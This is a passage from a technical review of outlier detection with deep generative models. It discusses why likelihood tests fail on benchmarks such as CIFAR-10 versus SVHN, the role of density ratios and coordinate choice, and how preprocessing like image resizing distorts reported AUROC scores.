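exceeds a threshold. This holds at every false alarm rate, so the ratio also achieves the highest possible AUROC, as does any other score that puts inputs in the same order.

A perfectly fitted model supplies only the denominator. Järve and colleagues work out when the denominator is enough. A score that depends only on p_in(x) can reproduce the ordering of r only if r is itself a function of p_in, say r(x) = g(p_in(x)). Multiplying both sides by p_in gives

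p_out(x) = p_in(x) · g(p_in(x))

Because the right-hand side depends on x only through the inlier density, any two inputs with the same inlier density must also have the same outlier density. Bishop assumed a uniform p_out, which meets this condition and makes the likelihood test optimal.

The likelihood test is optimal when outliers are uniformly distributed, but it can also be optimal when they aren't. For example, if inliers follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, the ratio of outlier density to inlier density grows with distance from 0, so the likelihood test is still optimal.

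Narrower outliers have the opposite effect. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, take inliers from N(0,1) and outliers from N(0,ε²), where ε is small. Under the exact inlier density, the average log-likelihood is

−½ log 2π − ½ for inliers, and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for outliers

The outliers score higher on average. The ratio is still a function of p_in, but it now increases with p_in, so the best test flags the most likely inputs and the usual test, which flags the least likely, is the worst available. The exact model's AUROC is (2/π) arctan ε, or 0.063 for ε = 0.1, which happens to equal the normalizing flow's figure for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The example is one-dimensional and involves no neural network or estimation error.

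For images, the uniformity assumption means that outliers have uniformly random pixel values, so they look like television static. The likelihood test is therefore optimal for detecting static, and the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 did assign random pixels a far lower likelihood than photographs. Images of house numbers don't look like static, so the optimality proof doesn't apply to them.

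### Uniform in which coordinates?

Le Lan and Dinh raise a deeper problem. The way inputs are represented affects both whether outliers are uniformly distributed and how inputs rank by density.

If inliers have density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, the point 0.9 has density 1.8 and the point 0.1 has density 0.2, so 0.1 looks more like an outlier. Recording each input as y = x³ instead loses no information, because x is the cube root of y. By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is the old one divided by the derivative 3x², which gives 2/(3x). That is about 0.74 for x = 0.9 and 6.67 for x = 0.1, so 0.9 now looks more like an outlier.

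| Coordinate used | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| x² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x³ | 6.67 | 0.74 |

With the exact density and a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the likelihood test flags inputs below x = 0.224 in the original coordinate, but inputs above x = 0.975 in the cubed coordinate. In the squared coordinate, every input has the same density, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

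Linear changes, such as rescaling pixel values, leave the ranking alone, but nonlinear changes can do almost anything to it. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous positive score s(x) that stays above some positive minimum, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at each point equals s(x). The construction alters only the last coordinate, replacing x_D with

∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, from t = 0 to x_D

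A change of coordinates can give the data a desired density by stretching the space wherever that density is lower than the actual one and compressing it wherever it is higher. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Fixing the distribution in advance, for instance by mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, therefore does not determine which points are outliers.

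Le Lan and Dinh base their conclusion on a principle from classification. A perfect classifier of photographs would remain perfect if the photographs were stored in another lossless format, because the objects in them would be the same. They argue that a detector with unlimited data and an unlimited model should likewise flag the same outliers in any format. Density tests violate this principle. A defender could answer that pixels are a sensible format and that choosing them reflects useful knowledge. Le Lan and Dinh would agree that the choice of format can reflect knowledge about outliers, but they object that researchers hardly ever justify it.

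Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested how changing coordinates affects trained detectors. They work in particle physics, where inliers are ordinary collisions and outliers are signs of new physics. In their simplest test, each event had two independent values, drawn from N(0,1) for inliers and N(1,1) for outliers. They trained a normalizing flow and an autoencoder, which flags inputs that it reconstructs badly. They also trained a classifier to separate a pure sample of inliers from a mixture containing 10% outliers.

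In the original coordinates, all three detectors found the outliers. The physicists then passed every value through the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1), which makes the inliers uniform, and the flow and the autoencoder failed. After the change y = tanh(x + 2), both systematically ranked outliers as more normal than inliers. The classifier performed the same in all three coordinate systems.

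Exact densities would behave similarly. The exact inlier density has an AUROC of 0.70 in the original coordinates and 0.50 after the first change of coordinates, while the density ratio has an AUROC of 0.84 in all coordinates. The classifier had an advantage because its training data included outliers. The effects were smaller but not negligible when simulated collisions from the Large Hadron Collider replaced the Gaussians.

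Image formats also involve nonlinear changes. Le Lan and Dinh point to the tuning of camera sensors, high-dynamic-range processing and downsampling. To estimate roughly how large the effect could be, suppose a camera's software squares every brightness value on a scale from 0 to 1. This adds −log₂(2x) bits to the log density for each value x. An image at a quarter of full brightness gains one bit per dimension, while an image at half brightness gains nothing. This difference is nearly as large as the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow.

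However, coordinates cannot fully explain the reversed likelihoods. PixelCNN also shows the reversal, even though it assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabeling the 256 levels does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete inputs, but they add that the choice of how finely to divide the inputs is as arbitrary as the choice of coordinates.

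Li and colleagues give an example with discrete data, in which the training set contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and so are the breeds within each species, a perfect model gives each dog breed a probability of 0.0005 and each cat breed 0.05. Every dog then ranks as more of an outlier than any cat, because its breed is 100 times less probable. This ranking is useless to a user who wants to detect other animals, because it is based on the probability of each breed instead of each species.

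Le Lan and Dinh also built a picture to show that a perfect density need not match what people see. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are near-black shades spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than the white one. White and near-black pixels therefore have equal density, so a density test flags only the dark grey pixels, although the white ones stand out to a viewer. The dark grey pixels are rarer than the white ones, so the test isn't absurd, but it doesn't measure how odd a pixel looks.

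The density ratio avoids the coordinate problem because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. In the first example, if outliers are uniform in x, the ratio is 5 at 0.1 and 0.56 at 0.9, whether one computes it in x or in x³.

In coordinates where the outliers are uniform, the inlier density equals p_in/p_out, so a likelihood test there is the same as the ratio test. Järve and colleagues suspect that such coordinates always exist. Le Lan and Dinh describe a standard construction that produces them for any outlier density that is positive throughout a convex region containing the inliers. But the construction requires knowing p_out, and the likelihood test was meant to work without it.

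### No score beats chance against every outlier

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no function of the inlier distribution, whether likelihood or another score, works for all outliers. If a score can give different inputs the same value, there are outlier distributions on which it does no better than random guessing, even when it is computed from the exact inlier distribution.

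The proof keeps the distribution of scores the same and changes which inputs produce them. The example uses inliers from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, where density depends only on distance from the centre.

1. Draw a point from the inlier distribution.
2. If it lies in the upper left or lower right quadrant, flip the sign of its second coordinate.
3. Use the results as outliers.

The outliers now fill only two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the centre follow the same distribution as before. So do their likelihoods, and scoring inputs by likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.5. A test that measures how far an input's likelihood is from the average also gets 0.5, because it depends only on the likelihood. A score that checked the quadrant would reach 0.75.

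The result means that any claim to detect outliers in general, without describing them, is false. It does not show that these worst-case outliers occur in practice.

Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the typical set, which some researchers prefer to the high-density region as a definition of normal. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses contains sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the sequence of 100 heads. Yet 100 heads is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of those sequences with 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so the typical set isn't the only small set that contains nearly all the probability. Its distinguishing feature is that its members have nearly equal probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why that should matter for detection.

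People would still be suspicious of 100 heads. A natural explanation is that they have in mind a two-headed coin, which would produce that sequence every time. No comparable alternative would reliably produce one particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails. If so, they are using the density ratio again, with a guess about p_out based on their experience of coins.

Li and colleagues find the same arbitrariness in high-dimensional Gaussians. The centre looks atypical when judged by distance, since samples almost never fall near it. But the average of a sample's coordinates is almost always close to 0, as it is at the centre, so the centre looks typical by that measure.

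### Do the inliers and outliers overlap?

Zhang and colleagues show that no score is universal, but they still attribute the best-known failures to the model. Like Kamkari and colleagues, they find it implausible that the CIFAR-10 distribution includes house numbers. If it doesn't, a perfect model gives house numbers zero density and has an AUROC of 1. They acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption that the distribution excludes house numbers.

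A very small error in the model can make a likelihood test rank every outlier above every inlier. Suppose there are a million possible inliers, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible outliers that never occur in the training distribution. If a model assigns 1% of the probability to the outliers and spreads it evenly among them, each outlier has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Each inlier has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so the test ranks them all below the outliers. Yet the average log-likelihood of the inliers is only 0.01 nats lower than under a perfect model. With 100 possible outliers, the same reversal lowers the average by only 0.0001 nats.

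The alternative is that inliers and outliers overlap. No detector could then separate the two groups perfectly, and a wrong model could outperform the right one. Zhang and colleagues find these consequences implausible. They demonstrated the second with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using its samples as inliers so that it was the true model. They then trained another Glow on 40,000 of those samples for only 50 epochs. This second Glow fitted the inliers worse, with 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true model. But with CelebA faces as outliers, it had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true model.

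This is a weak argument against overlap, because a model's errors can plausibly improve detection, surprising as that may be. When distributions overlap, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best score is the ratio of their densities, so an error that moves the model's likelihood closer to that ratio will improve detection.

How far Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies also depends on whether the inlier and outlier distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot make a zero density positive, so it cannot rank outliers above inliers if the outliers lie entirely outside the inlier distribution. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the densities positive everywhere. They add that intuitions about high-dimensional space are unreliable, and that users often want to catch rare events that the inlier distribution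 does produce.

The reply about noise is correct, but it matters little for house numbers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from every possible clean CIFAR-10 image by a root mean square of at least five grey levels. Leaving out a constant shared by all images, the log density at the house number is at most −3,072 × 5²/2 = −38,400 nats. The log density of noisy photographs averages at least −8,900 nats. The noise lowers this average by about 1,500 nats, and the variety of photographs lowers it by at most 7,400, based on Glow's 3.464 bits per dimension.

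A perfect model would therefore still rank photographs far above house numbers. To reverse the order, a change of coordinates would have to stretch the space around photographs about 15,000 times as much, in every direction, as the space around house numbers. Squaring the brightness values, as described earlier, produces a far smaller difference.

Zhang and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, provided the five-level gap is realistic. Their argument does not extend to outliers that resemble inliers, such as an unfamiliar kind of truck or an early stage of a disease, because they are likely to overlap with the inliers. It also does not cover the models in actual use. A normalizing flow onto a Gaussian gives every image a positive density, so changes of coordinates can rerank any images the flow scores.

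Kamkari and colleagues object that a flow can give outliers a higher likelihood than its own samples, but this does not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the flow's distribution includes digits, though with negligible probability, whereas the real distribution of clothes excludes them.

### Choosing the second density

Many researchers have responded to the reversed likelihoods by dividing the model's likelihood by a second quantity. Zhang and Wischik object to calling these methods fixes because they consider the ratio the correct test to begin with. In their view, the plain likelihood test is the special case in which the second density is constant, as Bishop proposed in 1994.

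Finding extreme points is easily confused with deciding which of two distributions a point came from. Low density is a reasonable criterion for finding extreme points, much as in ordinary significance testing. But the density under a single distribution isn't enough to tell which distribution a point came from, since images of house numbers, for example, may come from another distribution without being extreme.

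The ratio also removes the entropy term that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem hold responsible for the high likelihoods of simple images. If r is the second density and Q is the outlier distribution, then

average over Q of log [p(x) / r(x)] = KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p)

The entropy of Q appears in both average log-likelihoods and cancels. What remains is a comparison of how badly each model fits the outliers.

In practice, nobody has the true outlier density, so each method needs a stand-in. Zhang and Wischik rewrite methods based on file compression, deliberately corrupted training images and even a classifier's uncertainty as ratios with different stand-ins. But any positive score s(x) can be written as a ratio by making the stand-in proportional to s(x) · p_in(x), so having that form is no evidence that a method is sound. The stand-in has to resemble the outliers that will actually turn up. Zhang and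 colleagues likewise conclude from their theorem that a ratio is optimal for the outliers its stand-in describes but gives up some ability to detect others.

### Better models can be worse detectors

Li and colleagues study how detection changes with a model's fit. In their simplest case, inliers come from N(0,1) and outliers from N(2,1). The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ, so it fits the inliers perfectly when μ = 0.

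The likelihood test then ranks inputs by their distance from μ. For a random outlier A and a random inlier B, A is farther from μ when

(A − B)(A + B − 2μ) > 0

The two factors are independent Gaussians with variance 2 and means 2 and 2 − 2μ. The first factor is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). At μ = 0 the second factor has the same distribution, so the perfect model's AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855. As μ goes to minus infinity, the probability that the second factor is positive approaches 1, and the AUROC rises toward 0.921.

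No score can do better than 0.921 here. The density ratio is exp(2x − 2), which ranks inputs by x. Distance from a point very far to the left gives the same ranking. The model still reaches 0.921 as its divergence from the inlier distribution, μ²/2 nats, grows without limit.

Less extreme errors are just as instructive.

| Model mean μ | Misfit to inliers (nats) | AUROC, outliers at 2 | AUROC, outliers at −2 |
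|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.919 |

The models with means −1 and 1 fit the inliers equally badly, yet one gets nearly the best possible AUROC and the other does no better than chance. Which one does well depends on which side the outliers are on. The perfect model does moderately well on both sides. An evaluator who tested only one set of outliers would prefer a wrong model to the perfect one and would not see that the wrong model does badly on the other side.

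Li and colleagues then looked for the same conflict in larger models. They modelled the features that a ResNet-50 classifier extracts from ImageNet images, using a Gaussian mixture with one component per class and a shared covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then degraded the model by gradually moving that matrix towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The likelihood of new ImageNet images fell, while the AUROC rose steadily on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the usual 1,000.

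A second experiment used RealNVP flows of various sizes, trained on CelebA faces, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The flows with the worst fit detected outliers poorly. Detection improved with fit at first, but then declined while the likelihood of new faces kept rising.

The third experiment used a Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet at a resolution of 256 × 256. Its denoising error, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, worked reasonably well for detecting plant and animal photographs from the iNaturalist collection but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The researchers added noise to texture images and found that the model often restored them accurately, although it had not trained on them. This shows that a strong generator can fail as a detector. It is weaker evidence about a perfect density, because the denoising error is only an approximation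 and the model surely has errors of its own.

Järve and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that better density estimators detect outliers better. They compared several density estimators on classifier features. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, their diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.87 on outliers similar to the inliers, against 0.69 for a single Gaussian and 0.63 for a Gaussian mixture. With a 200-class version of ImageNet as inliers, however, the diffusion model had an AUROC of only 0.52, against 0.71 for the single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model might have been poorly trained. That is possible, but the examples of Li and colleagues show why a low AUROC cannot establish that a model was poorly trained.

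A better fit can evidently help or hurt outlier detection. If a model misses most of the structure of the inliers, improving its fit will often help it detect many kinds of outlier. Once the model fits well, further improvement brings its AUROC closer to that of the exact density, which may be higher or lower than the model's current AUROC.

### An experiment with a known density

The true density of real photographs is unknown, so nobody can check whether a model's high likelihood for an outlier is an error. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* avoids this problem by generating the inliers from a known model.

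1. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder with a code of 64 numbers on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the truth, using a lower bound in place of its exact log density.
2. They drew 80,000 images from it and used them to train two other models, a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model.
3. To make outliers, they set half the numbers in the code to zero before generating an image. Zero is the most probable value for each number, so they expected these images to have a higher density than ordinary samples.
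4. They compared the likelihoods from the two trained models with those from the variational autoencoder.

Earlier studies found that energy-based models, unlike flows and PixelCNN, sometimes give images of house numbers a lower likelihood than photographs, which might be a sign of a better fit.

The outliers had higher likelihoods than the inliers under the true model, so a model that estimated the density correctly would have failed the usual likelihood test. Both trained models also ranked the outliers higher, but the energy-based model separated them from the inliers much less clearly than the true model did. Its likelihoods would have looked better to someone who expected outliers to score low, even though they were less accurate.

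The researchers attribute this to the energy-based model's built-in tendencies, which matter more than the data in regions with no training images. They suspect that PixelCNN and variational autoencoders have different tendencies, but they could not run the experiment in reverse because there is no reliable way to sample from an energy-based model. The outliers were also artificial. They came from the same generator as the inliers, so the two overlapped by design. The experiment shows that the energy-based model can err in the direction that makes a detector look good, but it does not show that this happens on house numbers.

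### What follows from a failed likelihood test

A low AUROC does not by itself show that a model fits its training distribution badly, because even a model with the exact density can produce one. Inferring a misfit also requires assuming that the true inlier density is very low at the outliers. That assumption is reasonable when the inliers are CIFAR-10 images and the outliers are house numbers, so Glow's result there probably reveals a misfit. It would be much less reasonable if the outliers were images of an unfamiliar breed of dog.

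A real error in the model may be too small to affect the usual measures of fit. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a normalizing flow can give chosen outliers a low likelihood if it is trained directly to do so. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with PixelCNN++ and found that the likelihood of the inliers could remain high. Two models of the same design can therefore fit the inliers about equally well and give opposite results on the same test. The network can represent a solution that detects these outliers, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training doesn't find it.

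A high AUROC is equally poor evidence of a good fit, as the degraded Gaussian mixtures show. Some researchers have nonetheless judged new generative models by how well they detect outliers. This can favor a model whose errors happen to lower its density at the chosen outliers, even though the same errors may raise its density at other outliers.

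## What do the usual pairs of datasets test?

A detector could score well with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers by responding only to smoothness. One can check whether a dataset pair requires a detector to represent objects by trying one that cannot. If that detector also does well, a deep generative model's high score on that pair is no evidence that the model has learned anything about content.

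### The white noise test

Wang, Dai and colleagues tried such a detector in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, the study that also tested models against a known density. They started from the typical set. One could test whether an image is typical by converting it into numbers that are independent for inliers and checking whether they have the right overall size. But imperfect models may not produce fully independent numbers, so they required only that the numbers be uncorrelated. Statisticians call a sequence of uncorrelated values with equal variance white noise.

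1. Write the image as a sequence. A 32 × 32 colour image becomes 3,072 numbers, row by row, with the red, green and blue values of each pixel side by side.
2. Predict each number from the ones before it, using a model fitted to the inliers, and subtract the prediction.
3. Divide each difference by its standard deviation for inliers. The results are the residuals T₁, …, T_d, where d = 3,072.
4. For each lag l, compute the autocorrelation, which is the average product of residuals l places apart: ρ̂_l = [1/(d − l)] · Σ T_t T_{t+l}, summed from t = 1 to d − l.
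5. Combine the autocorrelations into the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool for time series, and flag the image if the result is large:

Q = d · (ρ̂₁² + ρ̂₂² + … + ρ̂_L²)

If a residual helped predict a later one, the model in step 2 could have used that information. A good predictor therefore leaves inlier residuals close to white noise, while one fitted to other images leaves more structure in the residuals. When Wang and colleagues plotted the residuals of celebrity photographs, the faces were easier to make out with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 than with one trained on faces.

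They used only lags that are multiples of 96, which pair each value with the value for the same colour in a pixel further down the same column. Leftover correlations in images are strongest at these lags, and the other lags mostly add noise. With a maximum lag of 1,200, that leaves 12 lags. For independent Gaussian residuals, Q would average about 12, with a standard deviation of about 5. Because an image contains 3,072 values, a correlation of just 0.1 at one lag adds 3,072 × 0.1², or about 31, to Q, which is roughly six standard deviations.

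The predictor in step 2 can be a deep autoregressive model or a linear one, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of the earlier values. The linear version needs only the mean and covariance of the training images, so it amounts to a single multivariate Gaussian. The log-likelihood under that Gaussian is

log p(x) = constant − ½ (T₁² + T₂² + … + T_d²)

The likelihood test and the white noise test use the same residuals, but the likelihood depends only on their size, while Q also depends on their order. For example, residuals that alternate between two numbers can have exactly the average square expected of an inlier, and so an ordinary likelihood, yet be perfectly correlated at lag 2.

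### A linear test on the standard pairs

The table gives AUROCs for both tests. The deep model is PixelSNAIL, another autoregressive network, when TinyImageNet supplies the inliers, and PixelCNN++ otherwise.

| Inliers | Outliers | Gaussian, likelihood | Gaussian, white noise | Deep model, likelihood | Deep model, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
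| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

With CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers, the Gaussian scored 0.02 by likelihood and 0.95 by the white noise test. With TinyImageNet as inliers, it scored 0.00 and 0.99. In these experiments, the residuals for house numbers were smaller than those for photographs but more correlated from row to row. The linear white noise test beat the deep version on five of the six pairs.

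A Gaussian records only the average value at each position and how values at different positions vary together, so it has no representation of a wheel or a digit. Wang and colleagues infer that detectors can do well on these pairs by exploiting mostly low-level differences, and that it is unclear whether the pairs can be used to test sensitivity to content. A deep model with a high score might still rely on content, but we can't tell from the score.

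They also infer that a failed likelihood test does not prove that a model is badly fitted. The same trained model can fail the likelihood test and pass the white noise test, so it must contain information that distinguishes the outliers. But the white noise test needs only an accurate prediction of each value, which is much easier to learn than a full density, so passing it does not show that the density is right. A Gaussian is also a crude model of photographs, so its failure might come from a poor fit. Still, a failed likelihood test alone does not prove a bad fit, since even an exact density can fail it.

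### Different content, similar texture

Wang and colleagues next looked for tests that change the content of the images but change the texture as little as possible. They kept CIFAR-10 as inliers and took outliers from CIFAR-100, leaving out all vehicles and all animals except insects, because those classes overlap with CIFAR-10. Both datasets come from a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, which should limit differences in how the pictures were gathered and processed.

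They also added a version of the white noise test that subtracts a variational autoencoder's reconstruction from the image and applies the linear test to what remains. The table compares the results with those on SVHN.

| Predictor for the white noise test | SVHN as outliers | CIFAR-100 subset as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Linear, after an autoencoder with a 64-number code | 0.67 | 0.84 |
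| Linear, after an autoencoder with a 512-number code | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The linear test scored 0.95 on SVHN but only 0.60 on the CIFAR-100 subset, while the version with the smaller autoencoder rose from 0.67 to 0.84. An engineer who chose between them by SVHN score would pick the one that hardly detects new kinds of object. The likelihood test was of little use on the CIFAR-100 subset with any of these models, scoring between 0.49 and 0.59.

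Wang and colleagues take the 0.84 as evidence that autoencoders can distinguish images with different content even when giving them similar likelihoods. That is plausible, but the linear score of 0.60 shows only that one simple clue is nearly gone. Keyboards and skyscrapers may still differ from animals and vehicles in textures that a linear test misses.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for taking inliers and outliers from a single dataset: combining datasets can introduce unintended low-level differences, and detectors respond more strongly to those than to changes in content.

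For a stricter test, Wang and colleagues generated images with BigGAN, which takes a class label and random numbers as input. They set the label halfway between two ImageNet classes, then used the resulting blends as inliers and ordinary samples from the two classes as outliers. They picked the classes by hand so that the backgrounds would match, and shrank all the images to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Classes | Linear: likelihood | Linear: white noise | 64-number autoencoder: likelihood | 64-number autoencoder: white noise |
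|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea snake and electric ray | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Bus and vending machine | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Elephant and magpie | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The ranking of the tests changed again. With the smaller autoencoder, the likelihood test beat the white noise test on two of the three sets, although it had scored only 0.09 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The likelihood test did better than chance with every model on all three sets, while a likelihood-ratio score ranged from 0.48 to 0.93.

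These sets have weaknesses too. The linear white noise test reached 0.76 on buses and vending machines, so the blends must still differ from the ordinary samples in their simple correlations. Few users will need to tell a bus from a blend of a bus and a vending machine. But the experiment does show that a ranking of detectors on the standard pairs does not necessarily hold on other data. Wang and colleagues suggest designing outlier tests for the problem at hand, using whatever is known about the likely outliers.

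### Two opposite results for a Gaussian

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, also found that the standard pairs are easy to separate. A weighted sum of pixel values fully separated FashionMNIST from MNIST, with every image in one dataset above a threshold and every image in the other below it. No such sum fully separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, and the best attempt misclassified 18% of CIFAR-10 images and 15% of SVHN images.

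A slightly more flexible classifier did much better on that pair. It was a network with a single hidden layer of three units, and its input was the first 30 principal components of each image. It correctly classified 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 99.1% of the SVHN images. The network had trained on both datasets, so it was not an outlier detector. But three hidden units can encode little about what animals, vehicles and digits look like.

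They then fitted a full-covariance Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to detect SVHN, with an AUROC of 1.0. The log-likelihood averaged 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,300 for SVHN images. Probabilistic PCA, a Gaussian with a simplified covariance matrix, also scored 1.0. Wang and colleagues used the same dataset pair and nominally the same full-covariance model, but their likelihood test scored 0.02.

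By the formula for the Gaussian's log-likelihood, a gap of about 204,000 nats means that the squared residuals of house numbers average about 133 more than those of CIFAR-10 images, which average about 1. An AUROC of 0.02 means that house numbers nearly always have the smaller sum of squares.

Neither resizing nor the scale of the pixel values can explain the conflict, because both datasets already consist of 32 × 32 images and rescaling all pixel values shifts every log-likelihood by the same amount. The two groups may, however, have treated the pixel values differently before fitting. Just and Ghosal's main text implies that they added random noise to make the values continuous, but their table captions imply that they added none for the Gaussian. Wang and colleagues mention no added noise when they describe their linear model.

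The two papers also scored outliers differently. Wang and colleagues counted low likelihood as the sign of an outlier, while Just and Ghosal trained a logistic regression to separate the two datasets by likelihood and reported its AUC. A logistic regression learns from labelled examples whether high or low likelihood indicates an outlier, so it can turn an AUROC of 0.02 into 0.98. Just and Ghosal's averages are evidence against such a reversal, because SVHN's average likelihood is far lower than CIFAR-10's. But a few extreme images can dominate an average, and neither paper plots the likelihoods of individual images under its Gaussian. The two papers don't establish why their results conflict.

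Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) provide a third measurement in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, their probabilistic PCA with 100 components scored 0.956, almost the same as the 0.958 that Just and Ghosal report. The results differ for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Mixtures of 50 and 100 Gaussians scored 0.23 and 0.24, and they report that probabilistic PCA also gave SVHN's house numbers the higher likelihood. They caution that both models fit CIFAR-10 very poorly, which may be the reason.

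Two of the three groups therefore found that simple Gaussian models, like deep models, assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. If Just and Ghosal are right instead, the Gaussian is no longer evidence that the failure is unrelated to deep networks. Either way, means and covariances are enough to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, since one group did so by likelihood and another by the white noise test.

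### Single pixels and edges

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, tried a detector that ignores even the relations between pixels. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the individual pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and scored images by likelihood. They measured average precision, which is the share of flagged images that are outliers, averaged over thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how many additional outliers it catches. Random guessing gives an average precision about equal to the share of outliers in the test set.

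| Outliers | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes), cropped | 58.06% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.77% |
| iSUN (photographs of scenes) | 99.21% |
| A CIFAR-10 class left out of training, average of ten | 11.17% |

This baseline compared very well with recently published detectors on four of the five other datasets, but not on cropped LSUN. Ahmed and Courville found that most of the LSUN crops show patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, and suspect that these crops get high likelihoods for the same reason as house numbers. An even simpler score, the total strength of the edges in an image, reached an average precision of about 87.5% on cropped LSUN.

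The last row is the most informative because its outliers come from the same dataset as its inliers. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so guessing would score about 10%, and the baseline scores only 11.17%. The colours of single pixels are almost useless here. This strongly suggests that the high scores in the other rows come from differences between the datasets in colour, contrast or processing, and not from the unfamiliar content.

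The resized version of LSUN has another flaw. Shrinking a large photograph to 32 × 32 pixels by keeping only the nearest original pixel for each new one produces jagged edges. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compared several ways of shrinking LSUN images and found that existing detectors had unusually low error rates with this method, which was the closest to the published benchmark.

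### Changing the texture and leaving the content alone

Some researchers have measured the effect of a low-level property directly, by changing it without changing what the images show. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, did this to correct a flaw in their own evaluation. Their detector measures the rate of change and curvature of the path along which a diffusion model turns an image into noise. The diffusion model worked at 64 × 64 pixels, so they had to enlarge CIFAR-10 images and shrink CelebA photographs, which blurred only the CIFAR-10 images.

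With CIFAR-10 as inliers and CelebA as outliers, the AUROC was 0.999. Shrinking the CelebA photographs first, so that both datasets went through the same enlargement, lowered it to 0.502, which is chance level, so the nearly perfect score had come from a difference in blur. Over all 12 dataset pairs in the study, the correction lowered the average AUROC from 0.942 to 0.850. It made no difference to CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because those images were already the same size.

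Even the method used to shrink CelebA photographs can decide the result. Bergamin and colleagues noticed that published likelihood scores for CIFAR-10 against CelebA varied widely, so they repeated the test with three common shrinking methods, which mainly affect how sharp the small images look.

| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bilinear | Lanczos | Nearest pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
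| PixelCNN++ | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hierarchical variational autoencoder | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The bilinear results for Glow resemble the poor scores in three earlier papers, and the nearest-pixel results resemble the good score in a fourth. Differences between the models and their training might also contribute to the disagreement among those papers. Still, readers cannot compare likelihood scores on CelebA unless they know how the researchers shrank the photographs, because the same Glow model can look useless or very good depending on the method.

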